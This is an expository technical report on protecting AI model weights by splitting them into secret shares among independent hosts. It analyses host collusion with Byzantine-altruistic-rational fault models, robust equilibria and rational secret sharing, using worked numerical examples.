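# Mixed Byzantine, altruistic and rational adversary models for hosts of secret-shared AI model weights

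## Splitting model weights among hosts

An AI model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has all of them can run or alter the model. A developer that does not want any single company to hold them all can use secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, to split them into shares and place each share with a different organisation, called a host. A few hosts cannot learn anything about the weights by combining their shares, but a large enough group can rebuild them. The safety of the weights therefore depends on enough hosts refusing to pool their shares. Mixed adversary models, which come from research on distributed computer systems, are a way to reason about whether hosts will refuse. They sort participants into Byzantine ones, which may do anything, rational ones, which break the rules only when they benefit from it, and altruistic ones, which follow the rules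 even when they would benefit from breaking them.

### Why a developer would split the weights

The American research organisation RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies of AI cloud services, counts them among the provider's most valuable assets. According to *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), companies keep the weights of models such as GPT-5, Claude and Gemini closed to protect what they spent on training and their lead over competitors. They do this mostly by controlling where the weights are stored, with private clouds, encrypted delivery and legal agreements.

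Model weights get harder to protect as they are hosted in more places. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 points out that in November 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer with partnerships across the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. A thief who breaks into any site with a full copy can steal all the weights, but with secret sharing, a thief who breaks into one host gets only one share, which is useless on its own.

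A cruder way to split a model is to cut it between layers. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) give each participant a consecutive block of layers and keep changing the blocks with random transformations, so that blocks collected at different times do not fit together. Changing them every 30 seconds adds only 3% to the model's response time. But each participant holds working weights for its own block, and participants who pool a full set of blocks from the same moment have the model. A secret share, by contrast, reveals nothing about even one layer. Long and colleagues reject secret sharing because of its overhead at scale, which is a strong objection to running a model on shares but a weak one to merely storing them.

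### How secret sharing works

The standard scheme is Adi Shamir's, from 1979. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define it in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*. The secret is the constant term of a polynomial, and each of the *n* hosts receives one share, which is the polynomial's value at one point. The polynomial has degree *k* − 1, where *k* is the number of shares needed to rebuild the secret, and its other coefficients are random.

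The smallest useful case has three hosts, any two of which can rebuild the secret. The polynomial is a straight line, and the scheme works because two points fix a line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7. The developer picks a slope at random, say 3, and takes the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, counting modulo 11 (that is, keeping only the remainder after division by 11). The shares are:

- Host 1: 7 + 3 = 10
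- Host 2: 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves 2
- Host 3: 7 + 9 = 16, which leaves 5

If hosts 1 and 2 compare shares, they see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step. The change of −8 equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. One step back from host 1's point gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. Any other pair of hosts gets the same answer.

Host 2 has only its own share, 2. A secret of 0 with a slope of 1 would produce that share, as would a secret of 4 with a slope of 10, or the actual secret of 7 with its slope of 3. Each of the eleven possible secrets goes with exactly one slope, and the developer chose the slope at random, so host 2 learns nothing about the secret from its share, however much computing power it has. If the shares were ordinary whole numbers instead of remainders, host 2's share would be the secret plus twice the slope, and the host could tell whether the secret was odd or even.

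For a real model, the developer converts each weight to a whole number on a fixed scale and shares it separately, using fresh random coefficients and a prime far larger than 11. Each share is then about as large as the model. A model with 405 billion weights at two bytes each is 810 gigabytes, so nine hosts would store about 7.3 terabytes in total. To avoid sharing each weight, the developer can encrypt the weights, give every host the encrypted file and secret-share only the key. Any *k* hosts can still recover the weights by pooling their shares of the key.

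Designs differ widely in their choice of *k*. In additive sharing, the shares are random numbers that sum to the secret, so rebuilding it takes all of them and *k* equals *n*. *Federated Inference* (2026) uses additive sharing among model owners who run the computation themselves, and the secret stays hidden as long as one of them is honest. By contrast, *Panther* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) spreads data over four cloud servers, any two of which can rebuild it.

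### Storing shares and computing on them

If the hosts only store their shares, anyone who wants to use the model has to collect *k* shares and rebuild it. The full weights then exist on a machine that needs a different kind of protection. Alternatively, the hosts can use secure multi-party computation to run the model on the shares without rebuilding it.

Hosts can add two secrets without communicating. If the two secrets sit on two lines, each host adds its two values, and the results lie on a new line whose constant term is the sum of the secrets. Multiplying two secrets is harder because the product of two lines is a parabola, which two points don't determine, so the hosts have to communicate to get back to a line. A language model multiplies billions of weights by intermediate values, and between the multiplications it applies functions such as softmax (which turns scores into proportions)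 that require even more communication.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run language models and related models under cryptographic protection, some with secret sharing and some with encryption. The largest conventional model run this way grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024, and it has not grown since, while unprotected models have passed a trillion. In the three-party secret-sharing system the paper examines, each further token (a word or piece of a word) takes 164 seconds for a model with 7 to 13 billion weights. The paper projects about 27 minutes per token at 70 billion weights and 2.6 hours at 405 billion. A 500-token answer from the 70-billion-weight model would therefore take more than nine days. The projections are rough,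 but no plausible error would bring them close to the speed of an unprotected model of that size, which needs tens of milliseconds per token.

Even these figures are too optimistic for a developer who distrusts its hosts. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the protocol and at most studies the data it handles, and only four defend against parties that cheat. Das and colleagues also take protecting the model to mean hiding a server's weights from its customer, whereas this developer needs to hide them from the server. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), one of the faster recent systems, beats the best earlier work of its kind by a factor of 1.24 to 1.50, but it treats the weights as public by default and protects the customer's prompt. Chen and colleagues do hide the weights from the clouds, but only for a two-layer network.

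The number of hosts is less of an obstacle. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with 11 to 63 parties. However, the tests all ran on eleven machines rented from one cloud company, so they measured speed, not whether independent hosts would follow the protocol.

No frontier developer has publicly reported storing or serving its weights as secret shares. Interest in confidential computing, where a chip runs the model inside a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot look into, is better documented. Irregular, a security company, has published a whitepaper on this with Anthropic. The weights are unencrypted inside the sealed area, so their protection depends on the hardware, not on dividing them among hosts. For large models, storing shares is practical now, but computing on them is not. Collusion among hosts poses the same threat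 whether they store shares or compute on them.

### Three failures to prevent

The worst outcome is collusion, in which *k* or more hosts pool their shares, or what they learn from them, and obtain the weights without permission. Hosts can also stop the service by withholding shares until fewer than *k* remain available, or falsify results by submitting wrong shares or wrong computations. Suppose host 3 in the small example above reports 6 when its share is 5. Anyone who combines that with host 1's share gets a secret of 1 instead of 7, and cannot detect the error from those two shares alone. A third share would expose the error, since the three points would not lie on one line, but it would not show which host lied.

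A developer can recover from the second and third failures with extra work. Withheld shares may come back, or the developer can issue new ones from its own copy of the weights. It can recompute a false result if it notices the error before anyone acts on it. It cannot undo the first failure, because a copy of the weights is as good as the original. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that models with openly released weights become harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights afterwards. He was speaking of deliberate release, but the same holds for a stolen copy. A court can fine the colluding hosts and order them to delete the weights, but the developer still cannot know how many copies exist.

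Collusion is also the hardest of the three to detect. Hosts can pool their shares outside the protocol, on a machine the developer doesn't know about, and keep serving the model as before, whereas a host that withholds its share is noticed at once.

### The assumption that hosts will not collude

Secret sharing offers no protection once *k* hosts pool their shares, so it depends on the non-collusion assumption that fewer than *k* hosts will ever pool them. According to *Silent Guardians* (2026), a design for evaluating decision trees on two servers, this assumption is inherent in keeping data private with two servers, and all existing designs of that type rely on it.

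The usual defence of assuming that hosts will not collude is that collusion would not benefit them. *Pura* (2025), which describes a face-recognition system, assigns its two servers to different and perhaps competing cloud companies, and argues that neither would give a competitor evidence of its own misconduct. Chen and colleagues rely on the reputations of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. *An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses at more length hospitals and banks that let a language model draw on each other's documents. It argues that such institutions are subject to privacy law and contracts, that collusion leaves traces such as unusual communication records, and that each colluder risks being reported by the other. It concludes that "rational, reputation-bound institutions will inherently refrain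 from collusion".

The same reasoning appears outside secret sharing. In *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe Talaria, a system that hides a customer's prompts from a single cloud by masking them and running the sensitive steps in a sealed virtual machine. They assume that the cloud follows the protocol because providers are "economically and reputationally incentivized" to do so. They list this assumption among the paper's limitations and add that Talaria does not defend against a cloud that is fully malicious or compromised by an intruder.

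Some defences do not depend on anyone's motives. *P²RAG* (2026), a document-search system with two servers, cites an older Microsoft statement that lists physical obstacles alongside conflicting business interests. The paper adds that intruders who break into two systems separately may have no chance to coordinate. It also points to existing products that divide trust this way. Signal's recovery service uses sealed hardware from different manufacturers, and a Coinbase wallet service divides the task between its own server and the user's device. A developer could do the equivalent by keeping one indispensable share itself, but it would then have to take part whenever anyone uses the model.

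The incentive arguments are plausible for the cases they were designed for. However, they don't quantify the gains or losses from collusion, and a frontier model may be worth far more to a thief than a hospital's records. Two companies that can ruin each other by revealing their collusion have a reason not to collude, but they also have a reason to stay silent once they have. Most importantly, each argument depends on the host weighing gains against losses and having a business to lose.

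### Three types of host and a running example

In game theory, a host's utility is a number that measures how much it values an outcome, including fees, fines, reputation and the worth of a stolen model. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each host, such that no host gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. It does not rule out collusion, because two or more hosts might still gain by changing their strategies together.

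A rational host departs from the protocol only if doing so raises its utility, and the designer knows its utility function. A Byzantine host may do anything, whether or not it benefits, and may collude with other Byzantine hosts. An altruistic host follows the protocol even when departing would benefit it.

An imaginary arrangement with nine hosts shows how the types combine:

| Hosts | Who they are | What decides their conduct | Type |
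|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Commercial clouds | Fees, fines and reputation | Rational |
| 6–7 | Clouds that one foreign state can command | The state's orders | Byzantine |
| 8 | A firm whose key staff want the weights made public | The staff's convictions | Byzantine |
| 9 | A non-profit institute | Its commitment to the protocol | Altruistic |

Here *n* is 9, and the number of Byzantine hosts, *t*, is 3. The developer still has to choose *k* and estimate *c*, the size of the largest coalition that might form among the rational hosts.

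The Byzantine label means only that the developer does not count on a host finding it worthwhile to serve faithfully. Hosts 6 and 7 may still do so for years. The three Byzantine hosts can act together without a common aim. The state may want the model for itself and the staff of host 8 may want everyone to have it, but both must first rebuild the weights.

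## The Byzantine, altruistic and rational model and why it leaves out collusion

The three types of host come from research on how people can back up their files on one another's computers. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) named their model BAR after the initials of the three types and built a working backup system on it. Much of the model suits a developer choosing hosts for its AI weights, but it leaves out collusion among rational participants, which is the developer's main worry.

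### Services without a central authority

In a cooperative service, such as Internet routing, file distribution or shared backup, the participating computers, or nodes, belong to different owners and nobody controls them all. Aiyer and colleagues argued that neither of two established theories was enough to describe such services.

Byzantine fault tolerance treats every departure from the protocol as a fault. It guarantees that a service works as long as the number of faulty nodes stays under a bound, often a third of the total. In a cooperative service, every node's owner may gain from cheating, for instance by using other people's disk space while offering none, so nobody can guarantee that the number of faulty nodes will stay under the bound. Game theory can handle any number of selfish participants, but its usual models assume that everyone is selfish, so a single broken or malicious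 node can invalidate their predictions.

Aiyer and colleagues also wanted proofs that cover every strategy open to the participants. They thought it was not enough to test a protocol against attacks its designers had thought of, since owners can invent others. A developer has even more reason to want such proofs, because fixing the protocol after a theft would not get the model back.

### Three types and two classes of protocol

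The nodes have the same three types as the hosts in the running example. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011) point out in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* that "obedient" would be a better word than "altruistic", since such a node does what its designer asked and need not be generous.

A rational node's utility function has to include both its costs, such as computing time, storage, bandwidth and the threat of fines, and its benefits, such as space on other people's disks.

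A Byzantine node may be misconfigured or hacked, or it may be "optimizing for an unknown utility function", for example one that rewards harm to the service. A Byzantine host can therefore choose its actions carefully. In the running example, the state that commands hosts 6 and 7 may weigh every move, but the developer cannot specify the state's utility function.

Aiyer and colleagues distinguish two classes of protocol. Both guarantee certain safety properties (nothing bad happens) and liveness properties (the service keeps making progress).

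- In an incentive-compatible Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, every rational node does best by following the protocol exactly.
- A BAR-tolerant protocol keeps its guarantees under any rational departure, so rational nodes may take shortcuts.

Every incentive-compatible protocol is also BAR-tolerant. Suppose a contract requires hosts to check every week that their shares are intact, but a rational host checks only once a month to save money. The protocol is then not incentive-compatible, but it may still be BAR-tolerant, because the weights stay secret and enough shares survive. A developer that cares mainly about secrecy can settle for BAR tolerance and avoid setting a payment for every small task.

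To prove that a protocol belongs to the first class, the designer first shows that it works if all non-Byzantine nodes follow it. The designer then considers every way a single rational node could deviate, such as withholding a message, altering it, sending it early or late, or sending an extra one, and shows that none would benefit the node. Aiyer and colleagues assume that every non-Byzantine node is rational, so they do not rely on altruistic nodes. Martin (2007), in *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services*, later observed that policing every node this strictly makes it impossible to benefit from the altruistic ones.

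### The BAR-B backup system

The backup system, BAR-B, has three layers. In the bottom layer, all nodes keep copies of one shared record and agree on the order of entries, so together they act like a single reliable computer. They take turns proposing an entry. If the proposer is slow, the others choose a new leader, who finishes the turn with the proposed entry or a blank one.

Selfishness increases the number of nodes this layer needs. Ordinary Byzantine protocols of this kind need 3*t* + 1 nodes to tolerate *t* Byzantine ones. In BAR-B, a slow proposer would rather see its own entry adopted than a blank, and could obstruct the turn to get its way. The protocol therefore bars it from the steps that finish its own turn, which takes one extra node, so BAR-B needs 3*t* + 2. With *n* nodes, at most (*n* − 2)/3 can be Byzantine. Nine nodes can tolerate two, and the running example, with three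 Byzantine hosts, would need eleven. This bound applies to keeping a shared record and doesn't affect how many hosts must pool their shares to rebuild the weights.

Smaller measures remove other incentives to cheat. A node that reports receiving no entry must pad its message to the length of the longest possible entry, so lying saves no bandwidth. Nodes also refuse to deal with a node that has failed to send them a required message.

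The middle layer assigns work to individual nodes. If one node complains that another ignored its request, no third party can tell which of them is lying. BAR-B solves this by sending requests through the shared record, where everyone can see whether an answer arrives. Because this is slow, a node normally records only a summary of its request there and deals with the other node directly. If it gets no answer, it sends the full request through the record, which makes more work for the other node than answering would have. For a 2-megabyte file, this threat cut storage time by 40% and traffic by a factor of five.

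The top layer is the backup service. An owner compresses a file, splits it into pieces, encrypts them and sends them to other nodes, which return signed receipts. If a node signs a receipt for a piece and later signs a reply containing different data, the two messages prove that it misbehaved, and anyone can check this proof without trusting the accuser. The other nodes then evict the culprit. Nodes also audit each other by comparing lists of what they have stored on other nodes and what they hold for others.

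On 11 machines in a local network, BAR-B stored 100 megabytes in 219 seconds and retrieved them in 90, and the data would have survived the loss of three nodes. Agreeing on one entry took less than 60 milliseconds with 5 nodes and 175 with 23. An earlier protocol that does not account for selfish nodes needed about 15 milliseconds on weaker hardware. The slowdown hardly matters for backups. The researchers ran all the nodes, so the experiments could not show whether real owners would follow the protocol when cheating would benefit them.

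### How the other assumptions fit weight hosting

Aiyer and colleagues had three groups of users in mind: 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations. They assume that a trusted authority decides who may join and that each member has one verifiable identity. Weight hosting easily meets both conditions because the developer picks its hosts and signs contracts with them. Known identities also make it possible to fine or sue a host. However, separate identities do not guarantee separate decisions. Hosts 6 and 7 are different companies with their own contracts and keys, but one state can command both.

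The assumption that the designer knows each rational node's utility function is less plausible. A developer can estimate what a cloud earns in fees and would lose in fines, but it has little idea what a stolen frontier model would be worth to that cloud, or what a third party might offer for a share. *SoK* (2023), a paper on online identity and trust, gives a similar reason to doubt the assumption. Rational nodes are part of a larger world, and outside influences are likely to raise what they think they can gain. Martin and Jung (2018), in *Rationality-proof consensus*, describe a trade-off for the designer. Adding costs and benefits to the utility function makes the model fit more real participants, but it also makes the rational participant craftier and the proof longer. A participant who acts on incentives the designer left out counts towards the Byzantine limit.

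Rational nodes in BAR-B also get a long-term benefit that greatly exceeds the cost of taking part. Eviction is a serious punishment because an evicted user loses their own backup. A host's benefit is its fee, which it may no longer care about once it has obtained the weights. *Asynchrony and Collusion in the N-party BAR Transfer Problem* (Vilaça, Denysyuk and Rodrigues, 2012) notes that earlier work on BAR assumed repeated interaction, and analyses a single exchange instead. Stealing weights is closer to a single exchange, because one success is enough. The threat of losing future business deters a host only if that business is worth more than the model.

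Finally, Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational nodes follow any protocol that is a Nash equilibrium, and that they stick to it when deviating would bring no net gain. The second assumption seems harmless, since deviating takes effort. The first is riskier, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains a node could make by deviating alone.

### Why collusion falls outside the model

Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational nodes do not collude, and write that "colluding nodes are classified as Byzantine". They leave relaxing this assumption to future work. Martin and Jung, one of whom also worked on the 2005 paper, explain that collusion may still happen under this assumption, but that any node that colludes counts toward the limit on Byzantine nodes.

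Leaving out collusion was a reasonable simplification for backups because owners encrypt their files before handing them over, so nodes that pool every piece still cannot read them. Two nodes could collude to cheat on storage, for instance by leaving the same receipt off both their lists before an audit, but they would gain little. Hosts of secret-shared weights, by contrast, together hold everything needed to rebuild the model.

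In the running example, a developer who assumes that rational hosts do not collude would miss a theft that five of them could carry out together. Suppose *k* is 5, and host 1 considers breaking the rules alone. By assumption, the other four clouds keep their shares to themselves, and so does the altruistic host 9. Even if all three Byzantine hosts hand over their shares, host 1 has only four and learns nothing about the model. It cannot gain, so keeping the shares apart is a Nash equilibrium. This holds even if the model is worth a trillion dollars and the fine for stealing it is zero. But hosts 1 to 5 have five shares between them, so they could rebuild the model and each keep a copy.

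The alternative is to treat every host that might collude as Byzantine. If that includes all five clouds, eight of the nine hosts are Byzantine. The weights then stay secret only if rebuilding them takes all nine shares, which lets any one host stop the service by withholding its share. The developer might argue that no more than two clouds would ever collude and count five Byzantine hosts instead of eight. But the developer would then be assuming how many hosts would collude, which the incentive analysis was supposed to determine. Later models avoid this by letting rational participants form coalitions and analyzing when a coalition would profit.

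Proofs of misbehaviour work when a node signs two contradictory messages or fails to answer where others can see it. Two hosts that pool their shares on a private machine do neither, so these proofs do not detect them. The hosts can also pass every audit of their shares, because they still hold them.

### What a tempted host expects from Byzantine hosts

A rational node's choice also depends on what it thinks the Byzantine nodes will do. Aiyer and colleagues assume that it expects the worst: the maximum number of Byzantine nodes is present, and they act so as to minimise its utility. Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, put this attitude into a formal definition. Each rational participant *i* chooses its strategy *s* to achieve

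max over *s* of ( min over *b* of *u*ᵢ(*s*, *b*) ),

where *b* is whatever the Byzantine participants do together and the remaining participants keep to their strategies. In other words, it picks the strategy with the best worst case. An equilibrium of this kind exists in a large class of games, but it covers only departures by one participant at a time.

Nodes in a backup service cooperate more when they expect the worst. A node that skips a message could be left with too few partners to use the service if the Byzantine nodes have also stopped talking to it, so it sends the message.

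With weights, the same pessimism makes the arrangement look safer than it is. Suppose *k* is now 4, so one cloud and the three Byzantine hosts can rebuild the model. In invented units, the cloud gains 60 if the collusion succeeds and loses 100 if its partners take its share and then expose it. Under the 2005 assumption, the cloud expects the worst from Byzantine hosts, so it expects exposure and refuses. The developer concludes that its incentives work. But hosts 6 to 8 want the model, and they harm the developer most by cooperating with the cloud. They have every reason to contribute their shares, pay the cloud and keep quiet, in which case the cloud gains 60 by joining them.

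Recent work on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls, starts from the opposite expectation. In *STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026), Byzantine players invite rational ones to help them spend the same coins more than once, and may bribe them with the proceeds. Each rational player then decides whether to join the coalition or betray it. *SNARE* (2026), a related protocol, also adds a share of the proceeds to a rational member's payoff when such an attack succeeds. Both models are closer to the situation of a cloud that host 6 contacts.

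### Why no strategy is best against every Byzantine behaviour

Wong, Clement and colleagues (2011), in *Regret Freedom Isn't Free*, show that many fault-tolerant systems cannot have a protocol that is the best choice for rational hosts whatever the Byzantine hosts do. With such a protocol, a designer would not need to guess what rational hosts expect, and a host would never regret following it, even after learning who the Byzantine hosts were and how they had acted.

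The argument applies to any service in which nodes must communicate to get a benefit, sending and receiving messages uses resources, a sender cannot prove on its own that it sent a message, and the service can survive some Byzantine nodes. If such a service had a regret-free equilibrium in which nodes communicate, some node would have to send the first message. If the recipient were a Byzantine node that had crashed at the start, the message would achieve nothing, and the sender would have done better not to send it. Any recipient might be such a node, so the only regret-free equilibrium is one in which no node sends anything.

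Knowing more about the Byzantine nodes helps little. If the rational nodes know which nodes are Byzantine, but not what they will do, Wong and colleagues find that a regret-free equilibrium requires cutting those nodes off. Even cutting them off is not regret-free if a rational node could sometimes have gained more from dealing with a Byzantine node than the cost of a message. If the rational nodes know what the Byzantine nodes will do, but not which nodes they are, the argument about the wasted first message still applies whenever the known behaviour is to crash at the start.

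The difficulty does not depend on message costs. A developer could fairly object that this proof does, since the cost of a message is tiny compared with the value of a frontier model. Abraham and colleagues suggest approximate equilibria, in which participants ignore gains below some small amount, and that would remove this particular obstacle. But the difficulty also appears in an example from Reynouard and colleagues, in which employees choose between two servers. The slow server always gives a payoff of 1, while the fast one gives 2 unless too many people connect, in which case it gives 0. The slow server is the better choice if Byzantine colleagues crowd onto the fast one, and the fast server is better if they stay away, so neither choice is best in both cases. The cloud with the invented payoffs is in the same position, since it should refuse if the Byzantine hosts would expose it and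 join if they would not.

Wong and colleagues therefore recommend what they call regret braving, in which rational nodes choose the best response to the Byzantine behaviour they expect and accept that this expectation may be wrong. They try two versions, one in which nodes prepare for the worst case, as in the 2005 model, and one in which nodes assign probabilities to different Byzantine behaviours.

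They show that the worst-case version can work in a repeated game where nodes need contributions from enough others to benefit. Each node keeps contributing to those that have always cooperated with it, until more than *t* nodes have let it down. If a node benefits only when all non-Byzantine nodes contribute, this is an equilibrium even against coalitions of up to *c* rational nodes, provided that

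*b*/*γ* ≥ max( (*n* − 1)(1 + *δ*²)/*δ*², (*t* + *c*)/(1 − *δ*) + 1 ),

where *b* is the benefit per round, *γ* is the cost of sending or receiving a message, and *δ* is how much a node values the next round relative to the present one. The coalition must also be too small to manage without outsiders. With nine nodes, three of them Byzantine, coalitions of two and a *δ* of 0.9, the benefit has to be at least 51 times the cost of a message. A paid host could easily meet that condition. However, the coalitions in this game gain only by saving on messages. They have nothing to steal, so the result shows that worst-case expectations can sustain a service and leaves open whether they can protect a secret.

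If the cloud thinks its partners will expose it with probability *p*, it expects to gain 60(1 − *p*) − 100*p* from colluding, which is positive whenever *p* is below 37.5%. The developer cannot observe *p*, and the Byzantine hosts can lower it by building up trust or paying in advance. A cautious developer should therefore set *p* to zero and check whether the cloud would still refuse to collude if every Byzantine host cooperated and kept the secret. With these numbers it would not, because only the fear of betrayal deterred it.

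## Models that allow coalitions alongside malicious hosts

A developer judging whether hosts will collude needs a model in which several rational hosts can act together and Byzantine hosts can help them. Cryptographers and game theorists published such models from 2006 onwards, but they were studying how to get selfish people who hold shares of a secret to rebuild it. Their definitions are useful for hosting AI weights, but many of their theorems are not, because a developer wants the hosts to keep their shares apart.

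### Rational secret sharing

Ordinary secret sharing assumes that honest participants will send in their shares to rebuild the secret. *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) studies the case where every participant is selfish. It assumes that each one wants above all to learn the secret, and also prefers that as few others as possible learn it.

Suppose *k* shares are enough to rebuild the secret and everyone broadcasts simultaneously. A participant learns the secret if *k* − 1 others send their shares, and sending its own share has no effect on whether they do. Sending it can only help others learn the secret. Staying silent is therefore never worse than sending and sometimes better, so nobody sends anything.

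Adding rounds does not help if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to send a share in that round, so sending one in the round before brings nothing in return, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Halpern and Teague proved that no procedure with a known time limit works if participants repeatedly rule out every remaining strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

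Their solution is to keep participants from knowing in advance which round will reveal the secret. In the simplest version, three participants hold one share each and need all three shares to rebuild the secret. Each participant tosses a coin, sends its share only if the coin lands heads, and then reveals the coin. A participant that tosses heads but withholds its share learns the secret alone only if the other two also toss heads, which happens with probability 1/4. Otherwise the others see that it cheated and stop for good, so nobody learns the secret. If nobody cheats but they still can't rebuild the secret, an honest issuer hands out new shares and they try again.

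This version has a flaw. When exactly two coins land heads, the participant with tails receives both shares and learns the secret alone. Halpern and Teague therefore have the participants combine their coins in such a way that all three send their shares, or only one does, or none. If each coin lands heads with probability *α*, a cheat succeeds with probability

*α*² / (*α*² + (1 − *α*)²),

and the procedure takes 5/*α*³ rounds on average. Suppose the secret is worth 5 to a participant that learns it alone, 1 if everyone learns it and 0 if nobody does. Cheating is a losing bet only if its chance of success is below 1/5. That requires an *α* below 1/3, so the procedure takes more than 135 rounds on average. To choose *α*, the designer has to know roughly how much more the secret is worth to someone who learns it alone.

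### Robust equilibrium

Halpern and Teague considered only one player cheating at a time. In 2006, Abraham and colleagues extended this work to coalitions and to players whose utility the designer does not know. They call their main concept a (*k*, *t*)-robust equilibrium, where *k* is the maximum coalition size. In this report, *c* is the maximum coalition size, and *k* remains the number of shares needed to rebuild the weights.

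Let *C* be a coalition of at most *c* rational hosts and *T* a separate set of at most *t* Byzantine hosts. Write *u*ᵢ(*s*, *b*) for host *i*'s payoff when *C* does *s*, *T* does *b* and all other hosts follow the protocol. If *C* or *T* follows the protocol too, *σ* takes the place of *s* or *b*. Each of these conditions must hold for every possible *C*, *T*, *s* and *b*:

- Resilience: *u*ᵢ(*s*, *σ*) ≤ *u*ᵢ(*σ*, *σ*) for every *i* in *C*. No member of a coalition gains by departing from the protocol while everyone else follows it.
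- Immunity: *u*ᵢ(*σ*, *b*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*σ*, *σ*) for every *i* outside *T*. The Byzantine hosts cannot lower anyone else's payoff.
- Robustness: *u*ᵢ(*s*, *b*) ≤ *u*ᵢ(*σ*, *b*) for every *i* in *C*. No member of a coalition gains by departing, whatever the Byzantine hosts do.

A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which *c* is 1 and *t* is 0.

Robustness avoids the misplaced pessimism of the original BAR model because its condition must hold for every *b*, including silence. The earlier arrangement therefore fails, since only the fear of exposure deterred the cloud. Wong and colleagues prove that many services have no such protocol, but their proof relies on messages having a cost. It does not apply here because Abraham and colleagues assume that payoffs depend only on who ends up with the secret.

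The 2006 definition also forbids departures that benefit just one member of the coalition, since that member might control, threaten or pay the others. Suppose three clouds could steal the model, and one would gain 60 while the other two would each lose 10. A definition that forbids only departures that benefit every member would count this arrangement as safe. But the first cloud could pay the others 15 each, leaving all three better off. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) take the weaker definition as standard and call the stricter one strong robustness. They also make immunity an explicit part of robust equilibrium.

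Under their 2007 definitions, coalition members can talk in private, which can destroy an equilibrium. In a simplified version of their example, a player can bet on another player's secret bit, winning 5 if right and losing 5 if wrong, or can pass and receive 1. Guessing the bit earns 0 on average, so the player passes. If the other player reveals the bit, betting earns 5, so the player bets instead. A host's share is the same kind of private information, so an analysis of collusion has to assume that coalition members tell each other everything they hold.

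Economists had already studied players who behave unpredictably. In *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, Eliaz (2002) considers a planner who sets the rules of a game in which up to *t* of the *n* players may be "faulty", meaning that they may make mistakes, be malicious or have preferences that nobody else knows. In his equilibrium, each remaining player does best by playing its part, whoever the faulty players are and whatever they do. He also requires that the outcome stay among those the planner wants even when the faulty players depart from the equilibrium. He proved that a planner can achieve a broad class of goals this way if there are at least three players and *t* is less than *n*/2 − 1, which allows three faulty players out of nine. He does not consider coalitions of rational players.

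### A protocol with no honest parties

*Rationality and Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Party Computation* (Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos, 2006) presents a mixed-behaviour model with no honest parties. Some parties are rational, and a single adversary, which may do anything, controls the rest. The parties want to compute a function of their private inputs. A rational party's utility rises with what it learns about the result and falls with what other rational parties learn about it.

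The protocol uses the same idea of test rounds:

1. Each party publishes a commitment to its input, which hides the input but prevents the party from changing it later.
2. The parties jointly compute shares of either the real result or a worthless zero, each with probability 1/2. It takes *k* = ⌈*n*/2⌉ shares (half the parties, rounded up) to find out which.
3. All parties broadcast their shares at the same moment.
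4. If the shares reveal the real result, the parties are finished. If they reveal a zero and everyone sent a correct share, the parties return to step 2. If they reveal a zero and a share is missing, they stop for good.

At each step, every party also proves cryptographically that it followed the rules, without revealing anything else. A party stops if it sees a failed proof during the joint computation.

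Rational parties follow this protocol because withholding a share cannot help them. The adversary may control up to ⌈*n*/2⌉ − 2 parties. With nine parties, *k* is 5 and the adversary controls at most three, so at least six are rational. If one of the six withholds its share, the other five still have enough shares. In a real round, everyone still learns the result. In a test round, withholding ends the procedure and the party that withheld learns nothing. This holds however much a party would value learning the result alone, so the designer does not need to know that value. Halpern and Teague had left open whether such a protocol was possible.

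The adversary is limited for a similar reason. If it controlled four of the nine parties, it could give their four shares to one rational party, which would add its own, learn the result and leave. The other four parties would have only four shares, too few to finish.

Lysyanskaya and Triandopoulos also give rational parties a reason not to collude. A party that receives any message outside the broadcast channel must permanently stop cooperating, unless it knows the adversary sent the message, in which case it ignores the message. Anyone who proposes a private deal therefore risks never learning the result. However, this rule also lets one malicious party stop the whole computation.

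### Doing without a trusted mediator

A mediator is a trusted party that collects everyone's inputs and tells each participant only what it is supposed to know. If hosts could send their shares to a mediator that ran the model and returned only the answers, they would not need to compute on shares. But the mediator would hold the rebuilt weights, so an attacker could steal them all from one place. The question is when hosts can get the same result without a mediator by exchanging messages among themselves, which game theorists call cheap talk.

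Abraham, Dolev and Halpern gave the conditions under which participants can replace a mediator in any robust equilibrium. All of these conditions assume that messages arrive on time over private channels. The last column gives the smallest number of hosts for the running example with coalitions of up to two clouds (*t* = 3 and *c* = 2).

| Condition | Further assumptions | Hosts needed |
|---|---|---|
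| *n* > 3(*c* + *t*) | None | 16 |
| *n* > 2*c* + 3*t* | Known utilities and a way to punish departures | 14 |
| *n* > *c* + 3*t* | Cryptography; small gains from departing remain possible | 12 |
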